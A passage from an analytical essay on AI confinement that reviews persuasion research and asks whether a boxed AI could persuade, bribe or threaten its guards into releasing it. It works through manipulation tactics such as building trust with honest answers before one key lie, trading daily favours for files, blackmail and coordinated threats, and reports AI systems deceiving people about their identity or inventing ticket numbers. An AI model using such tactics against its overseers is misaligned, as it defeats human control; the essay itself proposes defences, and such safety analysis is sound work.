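The experiment is weak evidence about what a stronger system might do with 55 words. The models were told to persuade with information, which is probably the wrong approach for short messages, and nobody had trained them to persuade in few words. The experiment also didn't test the kind of system Chalmers and Yudkowsky had in mind, one that could find the few words that matter to a particular person.

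The experiment also did not test the much tighter limits that Armstrong proposed. At roughly one bit per letter, a 55-word message carries about 300 bits, as much as nearly 200 answers of "yes", "no" or "undetermined". No one has measured the effects of limits that tight, although it seems unlikely that an AI could convey 12 factual claims under them in a 14-minute conversation. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it doesn't show which limit a project should choose if it can adopt only one.

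### From opinions to actions

An AI gains nothing from a guard who agrees with it but does not act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did after a conversation. The researchers recruited 14,779 British adults and assigned each of them a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. Most participants talked to an AI that was instructed to get them to sign without revealing its purpose. The rest discussed a neutral topic. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive messages from the campaign.

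In the first of two studies, a conversation averaging seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. In the second study, in March 2026, the increase was 19.7 points. Both figures measure how many more people signed, so they aren't directly comparable with the 13-point shift in average opinion.

The second study compared eight strategies, including emotional appeals and facts about the issue. Giving facts was among the best ways to change people's opinions of a petition but the worst way to get them to sign it. Facts increased signing by 16.2 points, while letting the model combine all the strategies increased it most, by 23.7 points. Across the strategies, the study found no detectable relationship between how far a conversation changed opinions and how far it increased signing. But all eight were about equally effective at getting signatures, which would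 make a relationship hard to detect.

This complicates the case for a speed and length limit. Hackenburg and colleagues tested their limit on opinions, which respond strongly to the amount of information. If actions depend on something else, an AI that can write only 55 words might lose less than 30% of its ability to get a guard to act. Nobody has run the petition experiment with an AI limited in this way.

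The AI increased petition signing mostly by getting existing supporters to act, while it changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition. Similarly, a confined AI might achieve more by appealing to a guard who already has doubts about confinement than by converting a firm believer in it. Many of the Americans who spied in recent decades also had a motive before anyone approached them.

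In the fourth experiment in the contest with human persuaders, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They first talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

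Here the AI did use facts, but they were about what a donation would achieve, which may differ from facts about an issue. A model that is good at explaining the consequences of a small act could also explain to a guard that access to a particular database would let it finish the analysis by Friday, and which patients would benefit.

### A week of friendly messages

Those conversations all lasted only minutes. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) ran one that lasted a week. They were studying romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals build an emotional relationship by text over weeks or months and then steer the victim into a fake investment. Gangs run it from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers. Insiders from the compounds told the researchers that staff already used ChatGPT daily to translate, polish and draft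 messages.

The experiment simulated the trust-building stage with non-romantic conversations. Twenty-two volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, believing that both were people. One was a university staff member with six hours of training, and the other was a program built mainly on Claude Sonnet 3.7. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

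The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human partner, and 46% installed the app it recommended, compared with 18% for the human partner. They sent the AI 70–80% of their messages. Several described it as a good listener, and one found the conversations almost addictive. When the AI forgot a name or introduced itself a second time, they accepted a simple excuse.

With only 22 people, those percentages represent about ten installations versus four. The two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, so the apps may explain some of the gap. The staff did this as one of their ordinary duties, whereas a real fraudster has far more practice and much stronger motives. The volunteers had also agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner.

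Still, the AI did well without long messages or instant replies. It wrote 10 to 30 words at a time, and the researchers delayed its replies by some minutes to make it seem human. The kind of word limit that erased the AI's lead in political arguments would have made no difference here, because its messages were already short enough. Friendship seems to depend more on time and attention than on how much the AI writes. A project that limits how much its AI can write might therefore also want to limit how long any one person talks to it.

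Unlike these volunteers, a guard would know from the start that the friend is a machine. The program had instructions to deny being an AI, and three leading models with the same instructions denied it every time the researchers asked. Many people form attachments to chatbots they know are chatbots, so knowing may not prevent the friendship, but we can't tell from this experiment how much knowing would weaken it.

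### Right answers and wrong ones

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion with quiz questions, where it is easier to tell good advice from bad than in political arguments, which often have no agreed answer. Participants earned money for correct answers to ten questions, each with two options. Most chatted by text with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for being persuasive. For each question, the researchers randomly told the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer. Participants knew that the partner might be an AI and that its advice might not be helpful.

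| Partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |
| Paid human persuader | 78% | 62% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when it argued for correct answers, and lowered it about twice as much when it argued for wrong ones (15 points against 8). Even so, most people avoided the wrong answer most of the time.

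Not every model had this advantage. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was no more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first study, though it was better at arguing for wrong answers. Both DeepSeek v3 and the model in the first study are now old.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank as the quiz went on. At the start, its lead in how often people followed its advice was about 13 points, but this fell by about a point with each question, to about four points by the tenth. The decline was concentrated in the questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. When participants saw through one of these attempts and stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer, they followed Claude's later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%, which eliminated its lead. People who saw through a human persuader trusted that person about as much as before.

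This is good news for a project that can catch its AI in a lie, and it suggests that guards should regularly ask the AI questions they already know the answers to. It is less reassuring when nobody can check the AI's answers. The quiz-takers noticed deception when they already knew or strongly suspected the answer, but people consult an oracle mainly about things they don't know.

Liu and colleagues linked part of Claude's advantage in the quiz to words that express total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". But in the contest with debaters, the AI used fewer such words than its human rivals, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. Confidence may matter more in a quick exchange about trivia, where people have little else to judge by, than in a longer argument with dozens of facts.

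### Arguing with a machine

The participants in the contest with debaters didn't know whether they were talking to an AI, but a guard would. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which believing they were talking to an AI made people less resistant to persuasion. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies and always took the side opposite to the participant's, but some participants thought they were talking to an AI and others thought they were talking to a person.

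People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, many people said that an AI doesn't really hold opinions, or that somebody has fixed its position in advance. Objecting seems to have little point if the other side can't change its mind. But people also defend their own views by objecting, so those who stop become easier to persuade.

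Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* summarises work by Tormala and Lu. They found that people were more open to a message against their own position when they thought an AI had written it, because they considered an AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. A guard who has heard about AI manipulation would presumably not believe that an AI is less intent on persuading, but might still think that arguing with it is pointless.

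Other evidence is mixed. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* reports that people who debated GPT-4 were more likely to shift their opinions if they believed their opponent was an AI. But the study did not assign these beliefs at random, and people who have just lost an argument may prefer to think their opponent was a machine. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes another study, in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised it as an AI.

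A study of consultants suggests that training guards to argue back, which Tomaino's result might encourage, has limits. In the study, which MIT Sloan describes, consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to check a language model's advice on a business case. The harder they challenged it, the more strongly its replies defended the original answer. Of the participants in all these experiments, the consultants come closest to being professionals with a duty to check what an AI tells them. MIT Sloan advises checking the output outside the chat and having other AI systems monitor it, much like the wardens that Wachowiak and colleagues tested.

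### Does tailoring help?

Knowing its guard in detail would help a confined AI most if tailored messages persuade people much better than generic ones. In politics, they seem to work only slightly better. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* (2026), Hackenburg says that in the study with 707 political positions, a model's persuasiveness depended on its training and instructions, not on its size or on personalisation. He adds that tailoring matters less than many people fear.

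There is some evidence that an AI can be more persuasive when it fits its arguments to the listener. In a debate described by PsyPost, GPT-4 presented a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody, to Republicans as a source of growth and innovation and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality. One of the researchers thought that the AI's advantage came more from this choice of arguments than from how it expressed them.

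The two findings are easier to reconcile because experiments on "tailoring" typically compare a model that has some facts about a person, such as age and party, with one that doesn't. Both models can adapt to the person's replies. The University of Oxford reports that conversation persuaded people significantly more than fixed messages did, and some of that advantage may come from this adaptation. Knowing a person's party adds little when they are already explaining their objections.

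Making many claims may also substitute for tailoring them. If a persuader makes 37 claims, most of them can fail, since one is likely to suit the listener. In the study that UBC Science describes, the human persuaders were better than GPT-4 at asking questions to learn about the other person, while GPT-4 wrote four times as much. An AI that could make only a few claims would have to pick ones that suit the guard, so limiting its output could make knowledge of the guard more valuable. If so, a project that limits an AI's output has more reason to keep staff records and medical files out of the AI's databases.

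These experiments also tailored messages using the kind of information collected in surveys. None gave a model a person's private fears, debts or family troubles and measured what it could do with them. Mentioning growth in a message about universal basic income is very different from offering to help a guard's sick child, so a small benefit from the first doesn't mean the second would also have little effect.

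### Small favours and serious duties

In these experiments, the AI asked people only for a bonus of up to £4, their email address, or a few minutes to install an app. None of the researchers measured whether an AI could get a trained person to break a serious duty, which ethical rules make very hard to test. Gressel and colleagues chose a harmless app because they could not let an AI take people's savings. They warn that the 46% install rate is not an estimate of how many people would have lost money.

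Like these participants, and unlike an ordinary voter, a guard is paid to read what the AI writes and answer it. Outside paid studies, most people ignore most messages. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with a much weaker effect than a single open conversation produced in a survey. "Would a guard who expects manipulation give way?" covers that experiment.

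If a conversation persuades many more people to do something easy, such as signing a petition, it won't necessarily persuade as many more to do something hard. Suppose that people's readiness to act follows a bell curve, and that a conversation moves everyone by half a standard deviation. If 30% of people would have done the easy act anyway, 49% now do it, an increase of 19 percentage points. If only one person in 1,000 would have done the hard act, about one in 200 now does, an increase of less than half a point. This assumes that the conversation moves people equally in both cases. It would probably move them less toward the hard act, because someone with a duty to refuse has reasons to resist that a petition-signer lacks.

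The half-point increase makes the rare act nearly five times as common, even though it is much smaller than the 19-point increase. The risk from a single guard would still be small. But if 50 people on a site could each give the AI something useful, and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so rises from about 5% to about 21%.

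## Would a guard who expects manipulation give way?

The people in those experiments had agreed to talk to an AI or a stranger, and few of them had reason to be suspicious. A guard would expect manipulation and have a duty to refuse. Several writers argued in 2026 that AI is far less persuasive outside the laboratory.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the political scientists Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built a chatbot much like commercial ones and paid 3,160 registered American voters to use it. Everyone used the normal version for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, while the others kept the normal version. Some of those who kept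 the normal version then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hints moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as far. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hints would shift the result by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21.

The hints did little partly because they were rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to influence never saw a mention, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. The hints were also weak. Participants whose usual topics offered the most openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The mentions averaged about 54 words per conversation,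 compared with 212 in the open conversation.

A confined AI that only slipped hints into its ordinary work would therefore probably achieve little. The open conversation is more worrying for a guard, because it swayed participants even though they rated it far more likely than a neutral chat to be trying to persuade them (by 1.55 standard deviations).

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects on a larger scale and found almost none. One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted answered its chatbot. Of those who answered, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, or at most about one in 300 of those targeted. Covert influence operations have also done badly. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many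 operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli also points out that Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, since an advertisement can't answer objections and many other things affect an election. The campaign chatbots may not be a pure test of persuasion either. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using the chatbots to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

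In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) estimates that AI's real-world persuasive ability is somewhere between that of the median person and the median professional, such as a salesperson. Linch accepts the laboratory results but gives more weight to how little seems to have changed outside the laboratory. The estimate covers a broad range of skills, including diplomacy, mass persuasion and inventing ideologies. A confined AI needs only a few of these, mainly the ability to persuade one person by text, which is the skill the experiments tested and the one at which AI did best.

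### Who has to listen

Simon (2026) writes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuading someone is the "easy" part, while getting their attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Most of the AI figure is presumably the cost of reaching voters, since generating the AI's words costs almost nothing.

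Getting people's attention is a persuader's hardest problem, and this difficulty explains much of the difference between persuasion in the laboratory and in the world. It gives a guard very little protection, though, because the project pays the guard to read what the AI writes.

Simon's other point, that people's existing views are hard to shift, does apply to guards. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes the fullest case for it in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that evolution made people much less gullible than most of us suppose, because if listeners had regularly believed things that harmed them, they would have stopped listening, and communication would have broken down. People therefore check a message against what they already believe, and consider whether its source is competent and means them well. Mercier thinks these checks more often lead people to reject something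 true than to accept something false. On this view, propaganda mostly works on people who were already inclined to agree with it.

A guard who believes in confinement and suspects the AI's motives would start with two reasons to refuse. But a guard needs some knowledge of a subject to check claims about it, as the quiz experiment showed.

Checking whether a source can be trusted could even favour the AI. Suppose an oracle has correctly answered 500 questions about pumps, compounds and invoices. By Mercier's standard of competence, it has earned more trust than most colleagues, and a guard might start to take its good intentions for granted too. An AI planning to deceive its guard once, about something important, would have good reason to answer all the earlier questions honestly.

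### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award it a symbol called a delta.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes how they randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of AI reply. Generic replies drew only on the post. Personalised replies also used the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another language model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software wrote 16 candidates for each post and picked one through a knockout tournament judged by a language model.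 A researcher then checked the winning reply for harmful content.

| Source of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% |
| Generic AI | 17% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The human figure includes every direct reply, however casual. The researchers also compared the AI with experts, whom they defined as active users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The AI's personalised replies did better than 98% of these experts.

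The experiment was a serious breach of research ethics. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and the forum's rules banned AI-generated comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts' false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said the subject was important enough to justify doing so, and that telling people would have made the study impossible. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

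404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers* adds that the university's ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but its advice wasn't binding. Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish. The university promised that its committee would review such studies more strictly in future and coordinate with online communities first, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

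The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded 583 of them, or 55%, because they had since been deleted. If people who enjoyed the discussion were more likely to leave their posts up, the remaining 478 would overstate the AI's persuasiveness. People also risked nothing by giving a delta, and nobody checked whether they still held their new views a week later. Most importantly, they had asked strangers to change their minds, so they were nearly the opposite of a guard who expects manipulation.

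Still, these people gave their attention by choice, not as part of a paid survey. The result supports Simon's view that attention is the limiting factor, and suggests that AI can persuade people outside a laboratory when they do listen.

Linch compares the experiment with a test in which OpenAI had contractors rate arguments of the kind people post on the same forum. GPT-4o, one of the models the Zurich team used, ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers in OpenAI's test and roughly the 98th on the forum. The two tests measured different things, but Linch suspects that laboratory tests understate what the models can do. Linch was struck most by how easily the AI lied. Experiments that don't deceive people can't measure how much the false identities helped. Models also don't need a research team to invent an identity for them. ISPR's *AI agents create fake identities and deceive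 humans* (2026) summarises a UK AI Security Institute test in which new models adopted false identities to deceive people.

### People who took a model's side

Some people have acted on a model's behalf even though, as far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to make them. The closest real case to a guard who changed sides is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who decided in 2022 that LaMDA was sentient. Google had assigned him to test whether the model produced hateful or discriminatory language. He looked for a lawyer to represent it, and he broke Google's confidentiality rules by publishing his conversations with it. Just before Google suspended him, he emailed about 200 colleagues and asked them to take good care of LaMDA while he was away.

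In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend or a partner. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, found similar distress on a smaller scale when a companion's behaviour changed or its replies were not what the user expected.

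GPT-4o's defenders kept the model running for another six months, against its developer's original plan. But they were a small minority of several hundred million users, and Lemoine was one of many Google employees who had talked to LaMDA. A confined AI with four guards can't count on one of them being like Lemoine. An AI that a whole company uses is more likely to reach someone who is.

### Comparing a guard with a study participant

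A guard differs from the typical participant in several ways, and researchers have measured only some of them.

| What is different about the guard | Who probably benefits | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expects manipulation | Guard | Yes, in political conversations |
| Loses something by giving way | Guard | Partly, in games about keeping secrets |
| Has training in how to refuse | Guard | No |
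| Can consult others | Guard | Partly, with an AI adviser |
| Has to keep reading | AI | Only indirectly |
| Comes to depend on the AI | AI | Feelings, but not broken duties |
| Talks to it for months | Unclear | For up to eight weeks |

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short warning before they talked politics with an AI. The warning said that language models can sound confident, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, it reduced the change in people's views by 48%. Also telling some participants which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference.

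If a warning also cut the 13-point effect in the contest with debaters by about half, the AI would still move a warned person by nearly 7 points, about as far as professional canvassers moved people who had no warning. A guard would have had far more warning than the one paragraph Orchinik and Rand's participants read, which might help more. But the participants read theirs just before the conversation, whereas a guard might have stopped thinking about the warning by the hundredth shift.

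*A reason to refuse.* In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute describes the study that comes closest to testing people who have a duty to refuse. Her team had 16,000 people play games of deception in which they had an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI. Gausen reports that AI was "superhuman" at getting secrets out of them.

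This result is worrying because the players had an incentive to keep quiet. But it applied only if their partner was an AI, so some players may have given away secrets because they mistook the AI for a person. A guard would know they were talking to an AI. A player in a game also has much less to lose than someone who could lose a job or cause a disaster.

None of the experiments trained people to resist an AI and then tested whether they did. The coaching in the contest with debaters taught people to persuade, which is a different skill. Training could include having guards practice against an AI that tries to manipulate them, and a project could measure how often its guards give in.

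The AI "warden" that sent people private warnings more than halved a manipulator's success, but it had been told what to look for. Ordinary safety filters might be much less useful. Gressel and colleagues ran three popular filters on romance-baiting conversations, and the filters flagged none of them, because each friendly message looks harmless on its own. A coworker who read only one page of a guard's conversation might miss the manipulation for the same reason, and would have to read the whole exchange and ask where it was heading.

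*Dependence.* A guard would know that the AI is a machine. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,028 British adults who also knew they were talking to a machine. For four weeks, each participant talked for 5–10 minutes every weekday to one of five versions of a language model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm.

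On average, people's sadness when the conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week on a 100-point scale, though most of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. It rose with every version, but faster with the warmer ones. Over the month, it was about 6 points higher with the warmer versions than with the colder ones. Yet as the month went on, people found the warmer versions less engaging and felt less understood by every version. Kirk and colleagues compare this to wanting something more while liking it less.

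Participants who talked about their feelings also relied on the AI more than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7 points to 10 over the month. Reliance here included wanting to take problems to the AI and acting on its advice. A project could therefore reduce dependence by choosing a formal model and keeping guards to work topics. Denying the model its records of earlier conversations might help less, since people found the model just as engaging and likeable without them.

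The choice of guard may matter too. In another four-week trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or felt more drawn to it, became more dependent on it (summarised in *The User-In-Context Framework*, 2026). None of this work tested whether dependent people would break a rule for the AI, so a guard might become dependent on the AI and still refuse its requests.

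In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the effect of hints didn't clearly grow over eight weeks. This is some evidence against the idea that manipulation would slowly and steadily wear down a guard's beliefs, although a few passing mentions are a poor test of what months of argument would do.

The same experiment gives a rough idea of how long persuasion lasts. Before the main test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which in some cases had instructions to be positive about it. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. If the effect on a guard faded at the same rate, a three-week wait before granting a request would remove only about 40% of it, though the wait would also give colleagues time to examine the request.

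More time should help guards catch an AI in a lie, but only if someone can check what it tells them. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of reports about AI systems misbehaving in ordinary use, describes some deceptions that lasted for months. In one, the chatbot Grok kept inventing ticket numbers, review queues and deadlines for a user's suggested edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, and the user had no way to check whether they were real.

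The measured differences suggest that a wary guard would be harder to persuade than a survey participant, but not immune. Serious consequences for giving way and thorough training are the two things most likely to protect a guard, but they are also the least tested. Nobody has measured the effect of months of open conversation between an AI and someone who needs its help every day, the combination that would most favour the AI.

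### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

Much of the disagreement about stronger systems is about whether an AI could become far more persuasive than the best humans. One contributor to *Slightly super persuasion will do* doubted that this would happen soon. People have always persuaded one another, and those who did it well probably had more children, so evolution has had much longer to improve human persuasion than human mathematics. That may leave less room for a machine to do better. The contributor was unsure, though, because language models already seemed quite persuasive. If Mercier's theory is right, listeners were evolving better defences at the same time, which may also limit how persuasive an AI could become.

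Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, expects that AI could become much more persuasive than the best humans. Such a system would only have to be substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton or at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai; it wouldn't need hypnotic phrases or irresistible arguments. Linch considers superhuman persuasion a key ability in many of the earliest routes to AI takeover. Tadepalli, though sceptical about persuasion today, describes why it might come early: an AI could convince people to act for it before it could act in the world by itself. In a note added to the December article, Linch says superhuman persuasion now seems somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can fully automate AI research.

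*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes an argument that depends less on the AI's skill. People will have strong incentives to believe their AI, because those who check everything it says will work more slowly and may lose to competitors who don't. The AI could also influence a person's friends and colleagues, and most of what that person reads. Confinement would largely prevent this wider influence, as long as the guard's other sources of information didn't come from the same AI, but it wouldn't reduce the pressure to work quickly.

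Experiments can't yet settle the question. Gausen reports that larger models are more persuasive, and that extra training made small models as persuasive as the leading ones. Persuasiveness was therefore still rising over the range tested, and these results don't show where it would stop.

Premise 4 does not require an AI to be more persuasive than people. The prisoners at Clinton were not master persuaders, and they still found an employee who would bring them hacksaw blades. An AI no better than a good human manipulator could do the same if its guards were careless or lonely enough. Only Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that a careful guard's resolve would make no difference, requires an AI to be much more persuasive than that. A project could also limit what persuasion can achieve by not letting the person who talks to the AI make decisions about access. Even a fully persuaded guard could then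 only pass on a request.

### What developers track

AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included persuasion among its four categories, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk "medium". In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the list, saying it would address the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse.

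Google DeepMind went in the opposite direction and added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Its researchers have continued to study long-term influence. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days, and found that personalised models changed how people sought advice and shared information.

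Both policies mainly concern people who use a model to manipulate other people. In the confinement argument, the model itself manipulates someone who works for the developer, so rules for customers would not help. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers part of this case under "undermining safeguards", a risk that OpenAI lists for further research and tracks less fully than biological or cyber threats.

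## Could a confined AI bribe or threaten people?

A guard who isn't convinced by the AI's arguments might still help it for a reward or out of fear. Human prisoners can pay an officer in cash or have a friend follow him home. A confined AI has no money, hands or friends outside, so any bribe or threat has to start as text on a screen.

### What it has to trade

The only bribe a confined AI can deliver immediately is information. It could write a good essay for a guard who is studying law at night, or a plan to save a guard's failing business. A more capable system might describe an invention worth patenting. The AI could also promise things that it can deliver only once it is free, such as a fortune, or protection from whatever it does next. A cure for a guard's sick relative would be hard to provide even if the AI knew one. It could describe the drug on the screen, but somebody would have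 to make and test it, which takes months and involves people who would ask where it came from.

The AI can do some harm while confined. It can tell anyone who reads its screen what it knows about the guard, such as an affair or a falsified time sheet. It can also stop working, or hint that some of its answers will be wrong, which would alarm a hospital that relied on them. It can take revenge on the guard or the guard's family only after it is free.

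### When a bribe is worth taking

Suppose a guard cares only about personal gain. Let *p* be the guard's estimate of the chance that the AI will pay, *B* the value of the bribe, *q* the chance of getting caught, and *C* the loss from getting caught. The guard accepts if

*p* × *B* > *q* × *C*

Suppose the AI promises a guard £10 million for helping it, and a guard who helps has a 50% chance of losing £1 million in earnings, pension and legal costs. The expected loss is £500,000, so the guard breaks even if they think there is a 5% chance that the AI will pay. If they think the chance is 1%, the promise is worth £100,000 and they refuse. If they think it is 10%, the promise is worth £1 million and they accept.

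The AI can promise any amount, so it could offer £10 billion instead. If the guard still saw a 1% chance of being paid, the offer would be worth £100 million, far more than any guard stands to lose. But a sensible guard is less likely to believe a bigger promise. If the guard's confidence falls a thousandfold when the offer rises a thousandfold, the offer is still worth only £100,000. Nick Bostrom presented this puzzle in a 2009 dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades a philosopher to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward.

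The formula also leaves out what a free AI might do to the guard. If the guard sees a 10% chance that it would kill everyone, and values staying alive at £10 million, that adds £1 million to the cost of helping, even if the guard is never caught. The bribe that was worth taking before no longer is. But a guard who comes to think the AI keeps its promises will probably also think it less likely to kill anyone.

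An AI project could also change these figures by staging offers of bribes, as some police forces do to test their officers. Suppose half the offers a guard receives are staged. The guard's estimate of the chance of being paid should then fall from 10% to 5%, because a staged offer never pays. The chance of getting caught rises from 50% to 75%, because accepting a staged offer always leads to discovery. The expected gain from the bribe is then £500,000, which is less than the expected loss of £750,000. A reward for reporting offers would also help, particularly since the guard can count on receiving it.

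### Why would it pay?

If an AI promises to pay a guard for releasing it, it gains nothing by keeping the promise once it is free, unless it expects to need the guard again or to deal with other people who will hear how it treated the guard. The guard can foresee this before releasing the AI, and no court will enforce the deal.

An AI's promise to pay a bribe is more credible when paying would cost it little. £10 million might be trivial to a system that could earn billions, so even a slight tendency to keep its word would be enough to make it pay. Developers train today's models to be honest, and a guard might reasonably give some weight to that, although an AI that offers its guard a bribe has already departed from its training in one respect.

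To see what evidence could do, split *p* into two parts: the chance that the AI is *able* to deliver, and the chance that it would be *willing* to once free. Suppose the guard puts ability at 10% and willingness at 15%, so that *p* is 1.5% and the £10 million promise is worth £150,000. The AI now solves a hard problem for the guard, free of charge. If an able system would manage this 90% of the time and an incapable one 5% of the time, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) gives

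ability after the answer = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

That raises *p* to 10% and makes the promise worth £1 million. One free answer has turned a bad bargain into a good one, even though the AI has given no new reason to trust it. But even if the guard became certain that the AI could pay, *p* would rise only to 15%, because the guard would still doubt that it was willing to. A guard who put the chance of willingness below 5% would never accept, however many brilliant answers the AI gave.

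The AI can avoid most of this difficulty by never asking for release. It could give the guard one useful answer each night in exchange for one file each morning. Neither side has to trust the other for more than a day, and both lose something by cheating. Such an exchange tends to break down at the last trade, when neither side has future trades to lose. Release would be the last trade, so a self-interested guard might supply files for years and still refuse to let the AI out. The officers at Baltimore's jail had roughly this arrangement with Tavon White, who paid them out of a business that depended on his staying in the jail.

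A guard who has made several of these trades also has a secret to keep, and the AI knows it.

### Threats

A threat of revenge is also hard to make credible. If the guard refuses, the AI can take revenge only if somebody else releases it, and by then it may not bother. The guard's expected loss from refusing is the chance that somebody else releases the AI, times the chance that it would then punish this guard, times the harm. If both chances are 10% and the harm is £10 million, the expected loss is £100,000, well below the £500,000 that the guard expects to lose by helping. If nobody else could ever release the AI, the expected loss is zero and the threat gives the guard no reason to help.

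More guards can make such a threat stronger. If each guard believes another will probably give in, each has a reason to give in first and earn the AI's gratitude. At *r* = 90% and *w* = 50%, refusing costs £4.5 million. The fear could spread through a whole staff even though no guard would have given in alone. A firm rule that any threat leads to shutdown would prevent this by bringing *r* close to zero. It also gives a threatened guard a good reason to report the threat, because the guard is safest from the AI's revenge if nobody ever lets it out.

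An AI could carry out a blackmail threat without being released, but only if it can tell someone other than the guard. If its only output is a screen and the guard's colleagues read everything on it, making the threat reveals the secret, and the guard gains nothing by complying. If nobody else reads the screen, the AI has to wait for another guard's shift before it can tell anyone. Blackmail therefore works best where records exist but a guard can delete them, which is a good reason to keep logs that guards can't alter. Coercion was rarely the main motive among the known American spies, though few people may have faced it.

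### Copies of the guard

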